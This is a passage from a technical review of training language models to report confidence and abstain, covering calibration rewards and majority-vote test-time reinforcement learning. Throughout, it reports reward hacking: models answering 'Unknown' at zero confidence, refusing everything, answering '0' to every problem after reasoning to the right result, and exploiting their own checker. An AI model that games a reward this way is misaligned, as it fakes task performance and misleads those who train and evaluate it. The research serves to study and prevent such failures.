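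### Why the model also needs a reward for being right

The term −p(1 − p) depends on which answer the model gives. A model whose stated confidence equals p, its chance of being correct, scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.75 when p is 50% and 1 when p is either 0 or 100%. It can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The slope of this average is 2p − 1, so when p is below 50%, a small drop in accuracy raises the score. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly averages 0.79 if it tries and 1 if it writes an irrelevant word with zero confidence.

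Adding a reward of α for each right answer fixes this. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right then earns αp + 1 − p(1 − p) on average. The slope of this average is α − 1 + 2p, which is positive at every p if α is above 1, so the model always gains by becoming more accurate. With α = 2, trying on the 30% question earns 1.39 on average, while writing "banana" still earns 1.

When the weight α is exactly 1, a model that reports zero confidence gets the same score whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to find the right one. This is why Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use a weight of 1 and prove that a model still scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The two results are compatible because training can stall before the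 model reaches that best score.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether models actually exploit a bad balance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions with source documents, after removing some of the documents at random. The table shows accuracy by difficulty, with their rewards converted to the α used here.

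| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, α = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, α = 1/2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With α = 1/2, an honest attempt earns more than giving up only when the chance of being right is above 50%. As expected, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions. Models that exploited a reward in this way sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The same reward cut accuracy to almost nothing on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed it on BigMath, another mathematics set.

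With α = 1, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of correctness-only training on all four datasets. The stall that Che and colleagues warn about therefore seems to do little harm in practice, at least for this model.

Tan and colleagues also tried proper scoring rules that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. A perfectly calibrated model would score best under any of these rules, but real models are somewhat miscalibrated and tend to err in the direction that is penalized less. A developer who is more worried about overconfidence can therefore choose a rule that penalizes it more. However, under the rule that pushed furthest toward underconfidence, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33%, compared with 53% under correctness-only training, even though the rule gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

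### What the combined reward achieved

Che and colleagues used α = 2 to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of questions that had made it refuse everything. Over three runs, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

However, neither model stated its confidence in words. The researchers read it with a linear probe on the model's internal state after the question. Before training, the probe let through only 47% of a set of questions that the smaller model got right more than 90% of the time. Because the probe runs before the model writes an answer, it rates the question and can't take into account the particular answer that follows.

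The comparison was cleaner in simulations, where the model trained to report a confidence answered 44% of questions and earned 97% of the best possible score, with a penalty of 4.5 and the most informative signal tested. Under the same conditions, the model trained to abstain answered none. The simulations also showed that developers should keep scoring confidence below the threshold, even when users will never see those answers. When the reward was flat there, the learned confidence moved to the threshold, and the results were never better than with scoring left on.

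Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which trains a model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to guess. The classifier in the table is a second 7B model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

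| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA while losing less than a point of accuracy. But a model can achieve a low ECE mostly by matching its average confidence to its average accuracy. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. RLCR's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, and an answer threshold depends on that separation.

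On the other six datasets, the ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. On mathematics problems, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Fine-tuning on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR closed that gap, but accuracy on other tasks was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it.

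The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Learning confidence from sampled answers

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to state its confidence. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, turn repeated sampling into a phrase that the model can produce in a single response:

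1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, and group the answers that match.
2. Use correctness labels to fit a curve that converts a group's share of the samples into its chance of being right.
3. Divide the chances into five bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tune the model to follow each answer with the phrase for its band.

On SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, Llama-3.2-3B reached an AUROC of 0.78 after this training. Asking the untrained model for its confidence gave 0.55, and grouping 20 samples per question by meaning gave 0.60. Without step 2, the trained model reached 0.68. The curve doesn't reorder the answers, so it probably helps by spreading them across the bands. If most groups hold more than 80% of the samples, nearly all the answers would fall in the top band without the curve. Like any method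 based on agreement, this method can't flag an error the model makes consistently.

Teaching a model to say "very low confidence" requires training it on doubtful answers, many of them wrong, and the model learns those answers too. In a test with a small older model, Hager and colleagues raised the number of wrong answers per training question from none to three. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.76, but accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. In their main experiments, they allowed at most one wrong answer per question.

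An and Xu's method uses only two levels of confidence and rewards a model for marking an answer "sure" when at least half its samples agree. It did well on datasets it wasn't trained on. On their combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones, their Llama model scored 70.8 on TriviaQA and 61.3 on Natural Questions, compared with 65.0 and 49.5 for reinforcement learning with one uncertainty label per question instead of one per answer. On the training dataset, the two methods scored about the same, and R-Tuning beat both.

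In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) make it the goal itself that a model's stated confidence match how consistently its samples support the statement. They call such confidence faithful. For example, a model that answers "Mercury" nine times in ten is perfectly faithful when it states 90% confidence in that answer.

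Their method, RLMF, first computes a reward for faithfulness, along with smaller rewards for correctness, calibration and format. It then asks the model what share of its own confidence scores are faithful. If the model predicts F_pred and the true share is F_gold, the quality of the self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)².

When a response is more faithful than the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. The idea is that a model that can judge its own performance will improve more easily. The next table compares RLMF with the same reinforcement learning without the multiplier. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score measures how well agreement among samples predicts correctness. All figures are averages over ten datasets.

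| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, no multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

These large gains in faithfulness came from only 2,000 training questions, all from PopQA. It is less clear that self-judgement produced them. A model that misjudges its faithful share by 30 points still gets a multiplier of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect judgement, so RLMF nearly doubles the weight on all good faithfulness scores.

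Faithfulness also does not guarantee truth. The Llama model became more faithful with the multiplier, but agreement among its samples became a less reliable sign of correctness. The choice of training questions also mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues picked the questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen3-8B finished with an accuracy of 23%, far below the untrained model. This may be another case where training traded accuracy for a better confidence score.

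### Confidence as a sign of commitment

A threshold on stated confidence is useful only if the number reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either sent it to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know", a step it had not been told about when it gave its rating.

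Confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. If confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, we would expect it to predict both about equally well. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

The gap could arise simply because stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below 60% confidence, for example, its confidence would predict its choice perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for and examined the remainder in the four non-reasoning models. If the remainder were only noise, it would predict nothing. Its median AUROC was 0.64 for the later choice and 0.49 for correctness, so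 it predicted what the model would do but not whether the answer was right.

Token probability is a weaker measure for reasoning models, because the answer is often determined before they write it. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons available for those models.

Kumaran tested existing models without training them to report confidence, so the objection applies most directly to developers who ask a model how sure it is without such training. RLCR ties stated confidence to correctness during training, which appears to help. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 after RLCR and 0.50 after correctness-only training. The correctness-only model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA but 0.60 on the other six datasets, where RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.68. Repeating Kumaran's test on a model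 trained with RLCR would show how much of the link to commitment remains.

### Training a separate selector

Training a separate selector to decide which answers to show also avoids relying on the model's stated confidence, and it leaves the answering model unchanged. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3-14B in both cases. For the selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of its own answers, labelled by exact match.

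They tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and used their own version of the scoring rule for each. The "P(True) filter" shows an answer if the original model's estimated probability that the answer is correct, adjusted using 500 labelled answers, exceeds the threshold. The table averages coverage and score over both thresholds, and over three runs for the trained systems.

| System | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Score |
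|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the P(True) filter on average, and a smaller share of them were wrong, but the improvement differed by threshold. At 0.65, both systems showed about 41% of answers, and the selector cut selective risk from 23% to 16%. At 0.85, the filter showed only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21% with a selective risk of 11%. Nearly all the gain in average coverage therefore comes from the 0.85 threshold.

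Extra labels alone don't explain the result. When the researchers refitted the P(True) score on the same 8,000 labels, coverage and risk barely changed, because refitting can stretch or shift a score but can't change how it ranks the answers. The selector ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for P(True).

The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues varied the group size, the number of thresholds the model practised for each question, and whether the reward changed with the threshold. Their adjusted intervals for all three comparisons included zero, and the direction of the differences changed from run to run. One likely difficulty is that when no response in a group abstains, the threshold lowers all the rewards equally and so has no effect on the advantages.

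The comparison was also uneven. Each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions and took about two hours, while each selector trained on answers to 2,000 questions in under 40 minutes, not counting the time to generate those answers. More training might have changed the outcome. The selector also adds a scoring step after every answer when it is used.

The researchers trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it beat the other systems but still scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question. Raising the cut-off would barely help. At the 0.85 setting, the selector showed 4.3% of the answers and 66% of those were right, just enough to break even under the 0.65 scoring rule. The classifier in the study by Damani and colleagues also did worse outside its training data. Its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58, while that of RLCR's stated confidence barely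 changed.

Some of the shortfall on NQ-Open may be a grading problem, since exact match had marked many correct answers wrong. To check, Terven and colleagues replaced the automatic labels for the 150 responses in their audit with labels that ChatGPT had suggested and one person had reviewed. The selector's lead over the P(True) filter on TriviaQA barely changed, from 0.0183 to 0.0180. On NQ-Open, the selector's score rose from −0.012 to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to +0.006), so it is unclear whether the selector is better than abstaining every time.

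## Rewarding agreement when there are no reference answers

Most of the rewards described so far depend on reference answers, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for new or very hard questions. Some researchers therefore reward a model when its sampled answers agree with each other. The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025 to improve mathematical reasoning. TTRL also matters for abstention, because agreement among a model's samples is one of the main signs that it knows an answer, and TTRL trains the model to give consistent answers whether or not it knows the correct one.

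### Turning a vote into a reward

TTRL repeats four steps:

1. Sample many responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Treat the most common answer as if it were the reference answer.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model with GRPO, then sample again.

This is a majority-vote reward. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that takes the vote over 64 samples and updates the model on 32 of them.

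Early results looked very good. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single response was right more often than the majority answer among 64 responses had been before.

Other methods reward confidence within a single response, so they don't need a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these certainty rewards with majority voting.

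| Reward | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average distance (KL divergence) between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token probabilities |
| Low entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token, with the sign reversed |
| Sequence probability | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response |

### One question followed through training

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and various other answers 15% of the time. With 64 samples, the wrong answer wins the vote about two times in three. More samples make this worse, and with 1,000 the wrong answer wins about 96% of the time.

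Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error in the vote. One is sampling noise, where the winner among the samples differs from the answer the model favors overall. For a question with two possible answers, they show that the chance of this is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²),

where m is the number of samples and p is the model's chance of being right. It shrinks quickly as m grows. The other kind of error is that the model favors a wrong answer. Extra samples can't correct that. In the example, sampling noise is the only thing that gives the right answer a chance.

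He and colleagues work out what the reward does next. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If p is now the probability of the winning answer, the best solution changes it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). The table shows the result if that factor is 2 and the wrong answer wins every vote.

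| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 27.6% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The average reward is the share of samples that match the winner, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.96 while accuracy falls from 40% to under 3%. The first vote matters most, because after one update a vote among 64 samples would pick the wrong answer again more than 99% of the time. If the right answer had won the first vote and kept winning, accuracy would have risen to about 96% by the same arithmetic. Real updates are much smaller, so the winning answer can change for a while before one answer takes over.

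The theorem by He and colleagues generalizes this example. It assumes that the same answer keeps getting the most votes and that each update makes it more likely. The model eventually gives that answer every time, and the total probability of all other answers is multiplied by roughly e^(−1/β) each round. They call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. They extend the analysis to the certainty rewards.

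The theorem idealizes training in two ways. Its stated speed applies to full updates, while real training takes one small step per vote. It also assumes that the KL penalty is measured from the latest model in each round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the odds of the winning answer could never exceed e^(1/β) times their starting value. With β = 0.01, though, that limit is e^100, which is too large to matter in practice.

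### A rise, then a fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training on the true answers, or better. Later, the vote reward kept rising, but accuracy and the share of rewards that matched those based on the true answers both fell.

The researchers tried five rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

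The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average uncertainty.

He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it started with.

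Some models last much longer than others before collapsing. He and colleagues define the model collapse step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards match the true ones. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models reached it after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with reference answers. The researchers take the collapse step as a measure of how well a model's confidence matched correctness before training, and suggest it as a quick way to choose which model to train. Measuring it for all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

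Seven models from three families are a small sample. By definition, the measure compares the vote reward with the true reward, which a developer can't calculate without reference answers, yet the paper says the measure doesn't need them.

### One answer to every question

At the extreme, a model can maximize agreement by giving the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) described a similar failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Co-rewarding* that a model trained on its own consensus can settle on an answer that is consistent but wrong.

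In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, the model gave "0" as its final answer to two unrelated questions. One was about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the other was about the top speed of a wheel driven against friction. The model had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, in its reasoning. It still received the full reward for answering 0 both times, because all its samples agreed.

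Like the models that learned to refuse everything, this one could still work out the answers. It had learned to replace them with the same answer every time, because a constant answer earns full agreement on any question, no matter how hard. A test that checked only final answers would make the model seem unable to solve the questions.

The same model had improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra pretraining in mathematics, kept its gains from majority voting. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B did benefit from majority voting after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, and benefited more if they first gave it further pretraining in mathematics.

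### When right answers vanish from the samples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. Once the right answer stops appearing among the samples, even a perfect grader cannot reward it. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) study how this happens in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The window in the title is the early period when right answers still appear often enough for training to recover them.

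One experiment used TTRL to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Right answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the winning answers were still changing from step to step, but only 3.3% once the winners had settled. On problems that ended up worse or were never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third.

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer has changed since the previous step, as a warning sign. It needs no reference answers, and it fell before accuracy did. But it also falls when the model settles on right answers, so a fall shows that the winning answers are becoming fixed but not whether they are right.

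Across the models and tests, 44.5% of problems stayed reliably right throughout training, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, declined the most. It got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. This is hard to reconcile with Llama's reported accuracy on MATH-500, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Either many of the declines were small, or the reported accuracy comes from an earlier point in training.

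### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Sharpening can't explain all the gains from voting. If training only strengthened the answer the model already gives most often to each question, it could never correct a wrong majority answer on a question outside the training set. But Wilson and colleagues reported such corrections in experiments published in October 2026. They argue that the earlier theory treats each question separately, whereas each training update combines the effects of hundreds of questions and changes parameters they all share. At typical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

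The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on how their errors add up. Suppose 100 wrong votes each push the parameters by one unit. The total push is 100 units if they all point the same way, but only about √100, or 10, if their directions are unrelated, because the pushes then mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues call errors that point the same way coherent and unrelated errors incoherent. The useful signal is coherent because many questions reinforce the same good habits, so it grows in proportion to the number of questions in the batch, while incoherent errors grow only with the square root of that number.

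To test this, they calculated how training on each response would move the parameters of five Qwen and Llama models. They added up these movements twice, once with vote rewards and once with true rewards. Updates computed from true rewards on two different sets of questions had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.84, and vote updates matched true updates about as closely. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the cosine similarity between vote and true updates was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

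The next table compares different rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and shows why the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True reward, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True reward, flipped by response length | 20% | 0.29 |
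| True reward, flipped by response length | 31% | −0.13 |

Flipping rewards at random shortens the expected update but doesn't change its direction. If a share ε of the rewards is flipped, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the true one, so flipping 20% leaves 60% of its length. Flipping the rewards of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones creates a preference for short responses on every question, and when 31% of rewards are flipped this way, the update points away from the true direction.

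Training on majority votes also helped on questions where the vote was wrong. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the vote update as a whole raised the model's expected accuracy on 82% of them. Among the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 before training. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce.

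Wilson and colleagues call their result local because it compares single updates made from the same model. It doesn't show that two training runs end in the same place, and their runs didn't. After 20 steps, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when training with votes and to 84.5% when training with true answers. Errors from successive steps were also slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

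### How both accounts can be right

The two accounts mostly describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's wrong votes tend to have unrelated causes, such as a sign error in one problem and a misread condition in another. The effects of these errors largely cancel, while training on the right votes reinforces habits that help across problems. He and colleagues also saw this kind of transfer when they trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and two unrelated problems still went from wrong to right.

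Answering 0 to everything is a coherent error, because every question then pushes the model the same way. Wilson and colleagues' theory predicts that larger batches won't help once such a shortcut starts winning votes. Their measurements stop at step 20, but the model that answered 0 collapsed after about step 500. Nobody in these studies tracked the coherence of errors into a collapse, which would directly test this explanation.

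Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong labels alone are not enough to cause the collapse. For some training questions, they replaced the true answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced. In TTRL, the labels change with the model's answers. The replaced labels resemble TTRL's wrong votes but stay fixed, so a model that answers 0 to every question gets almost no reward.

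The effect of small datasets is harder to explain. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each, so problems in smaller datasets were repeated more often. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more. In one run, they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and the model still improved on two sets of competition problems. But Wilson and colleagues expect repeated questions to be more dangerous, because the same errors can accumulate.

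He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes a few answers without changing much overall. After 600 updates, training on 512 problems had moved its output probabilities about twice as far from their original values as training on 32 had. GRPO may also contribute, since a question stops affecting the model once all its samples agree. With 32 problems, the votes soon become unanimous and training stops changing the model, perhaps before it finds a shortcut that works on every question. A larger set keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree.

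This makes voting safer for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of questions than for general training. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of one competition set, accuracy rose and then held steady.

### What voting does to the signal for abstention

A model can abstain when its samples disagree only if some disagreement remains. Yang and colleagues measured how fast it disappears by training Qwen2.5-7B on the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster when the model was rewarded for matching that answer than when it was rewarded for matching the true one. Accuracy leveled off at about step 125, soon after agreement reached its maximum.

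In the main results, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 7.5% to 22.1% after training on votes and to 62.7% after training on true answers. The 62.7% is an upper bound, since that model trained on the answers to its own test. If the vote-trained model's answers agreed almost completely when its accuracy was about 22%, most of its unanimous answers were wrong. The gap between training on votes and training on true answers depends on the model. Qwen3-8B scored 33.0% on the same problems with votes and 34.1% with true answers.

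The invented question from earlier shows how this training affects an abstention rule. Suppose the model abstains unless at least eight of ten samples agree. Before training, when the two leading answers have probabilities of 45% and 40%, it abstains about 96% of the time. After five updates in favor of the wrong answer, it abstains about 0.5% of the time. The model has learned nothing about the question, but training on the votes has made its wrong answer consistent enough to pass the rule.

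Voting may do the most harm on questions the model knows nothing about. For the little-known chemist's birthday, the model gave ten different dates. Among 64 samples, a date that came up only three times could win the vote. If all 64 went into the update, GRPO would give those three responses an advantage of √(61/3), or about +4.5 each. A different date might win the next vote, but any date that gets ahead becomes more likely to win again. Voting can therefore train the model to give a false birthday confidently, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would leave the model unchanged here and a ternary reward would favor abstaining.

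The comparison by Wilson and colleagues provides little evidence about such questions. It excludes questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because the true reward gives no direction there. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, including any that the model never got right. The vote often still has an effect on the excluded questions.

The vote could in principle count "I don't know" as one more answer. The votes in these experiments were on final answers to reasoning problems, so they don't show what would happen. But refusals would have an advantage, because they all match one another while wrong guesses scatter. If a model refused the birthday question 20% of the time, "I don't know" would probably win, which is the right result. But suppose the model refuses another question 30% of the time, answers it correctly 25% of the time and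 otherwise gives scattered wrong answers. "I don't know" would win again, and training would then suppress a right answer that was more common than any wrong one. A model could also get full agreement by refusing every question, just as it can by always answering 0.

### Defenses

Several methods are designed to keep the benefits of voting while delaying or preventing the collapse. The table gives each method's average accuracy over three or four sets of mathematics problems. The models and problem sets differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

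| Method and model | Ordinary voting | With the defense | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding, Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.6% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| TTRL-Guard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 45.5% | not given |
| DistriTTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.5% | 58.8% | 61.2% |

*Co-rewarding* takes the vote over different responses from the ones it rewards. In one version, the model answers each question and a paraphrase of it, and the winning answer to each serves as the label for the other. In another, the votes come from a slowly updated copy of the model, so a change in the model's answers doesn't immediately change the votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report stable training, and the table shows the paraphrase version matching true answers on average. Both versions make the exploit harder to reach, but they still reward it. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every paraphrase,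 and the slow copy eventually picks up whatever the model learns.

TTRL-Guard, by Lin and colleagues, is meant to keep right answers from disappearing during training. It reduces the reward on a problem while the answer with the most votes keeps changing, and gives a small reward to runner-up answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where the vote was once contested but has since settled. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of only two or three problems out of 30. The method can't distinguish contested votes that settled on the right answer from those that settled on a wrong one, so it also holds back training on some problems that are going well.

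DistriTTRL, by Yang and colleagues, gives more weight to votes from confident responses and reduces the update when nearly all the samples agree. The table shows its best result, and gains on the other four models were between 0.5 and 2.3 points. This penalty for agreement contributed at most one point on any model, but it made agreement rise more slowly and level off lower, which matters more for abstention than a point of accuracy.

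Wang and colleagues make updates more cautious when the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It deals with sampling noise, and they don't claim it can correct an answer the model wrongly favors.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues look at the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step, they check which of the sampled answers the model currently finds most likely, and they reward responses whose own final answer becomes the most likely one early and stays so. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers. This could penalize a response that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0, but only while some other sample still gives a different answer, because the method needs another answer to compare with 0.

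All these defenses still get their labels from the model. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence. They therefore recommend tasks where finding an answer is hard but checking it is easy. For example, a computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, and these checks stay equally reliable as the model changes.

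The first test was a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, so the verification was not fully external, but checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution. Self-checking worked much better than an entropy reward. The rewards became less accurate at about step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but their accuracy then recovered. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts, so the method depends on the model following instructions well.

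Few of the factual questions used in abstention training have answers that a model can check by reasoning. A model that can't recall a chemist's birthday can't work out whether a proposed date is right. Someone has to look it up, or give the model a search tool and a source to check against.

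## What repeated rounds do to confidence and to expressed doubt

Voting makes a model's answers more alike because the reward favors agreement. In many self-training loops, there is no vote or reward, and the developer samples answers from the model, fine-tunes it on them and repeats. Models often become overconfident in these loops too, but a short calculation shows that training on their own answers isn't enough to cause this.

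### Why exact samples leave a model unchanged on average

Fine-tuning on a sampled answer y moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises log p(y), the logarithm of that answer's probability. Suppose the developer samples answers exactly in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes with the parameters, the average direction of the update is

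Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

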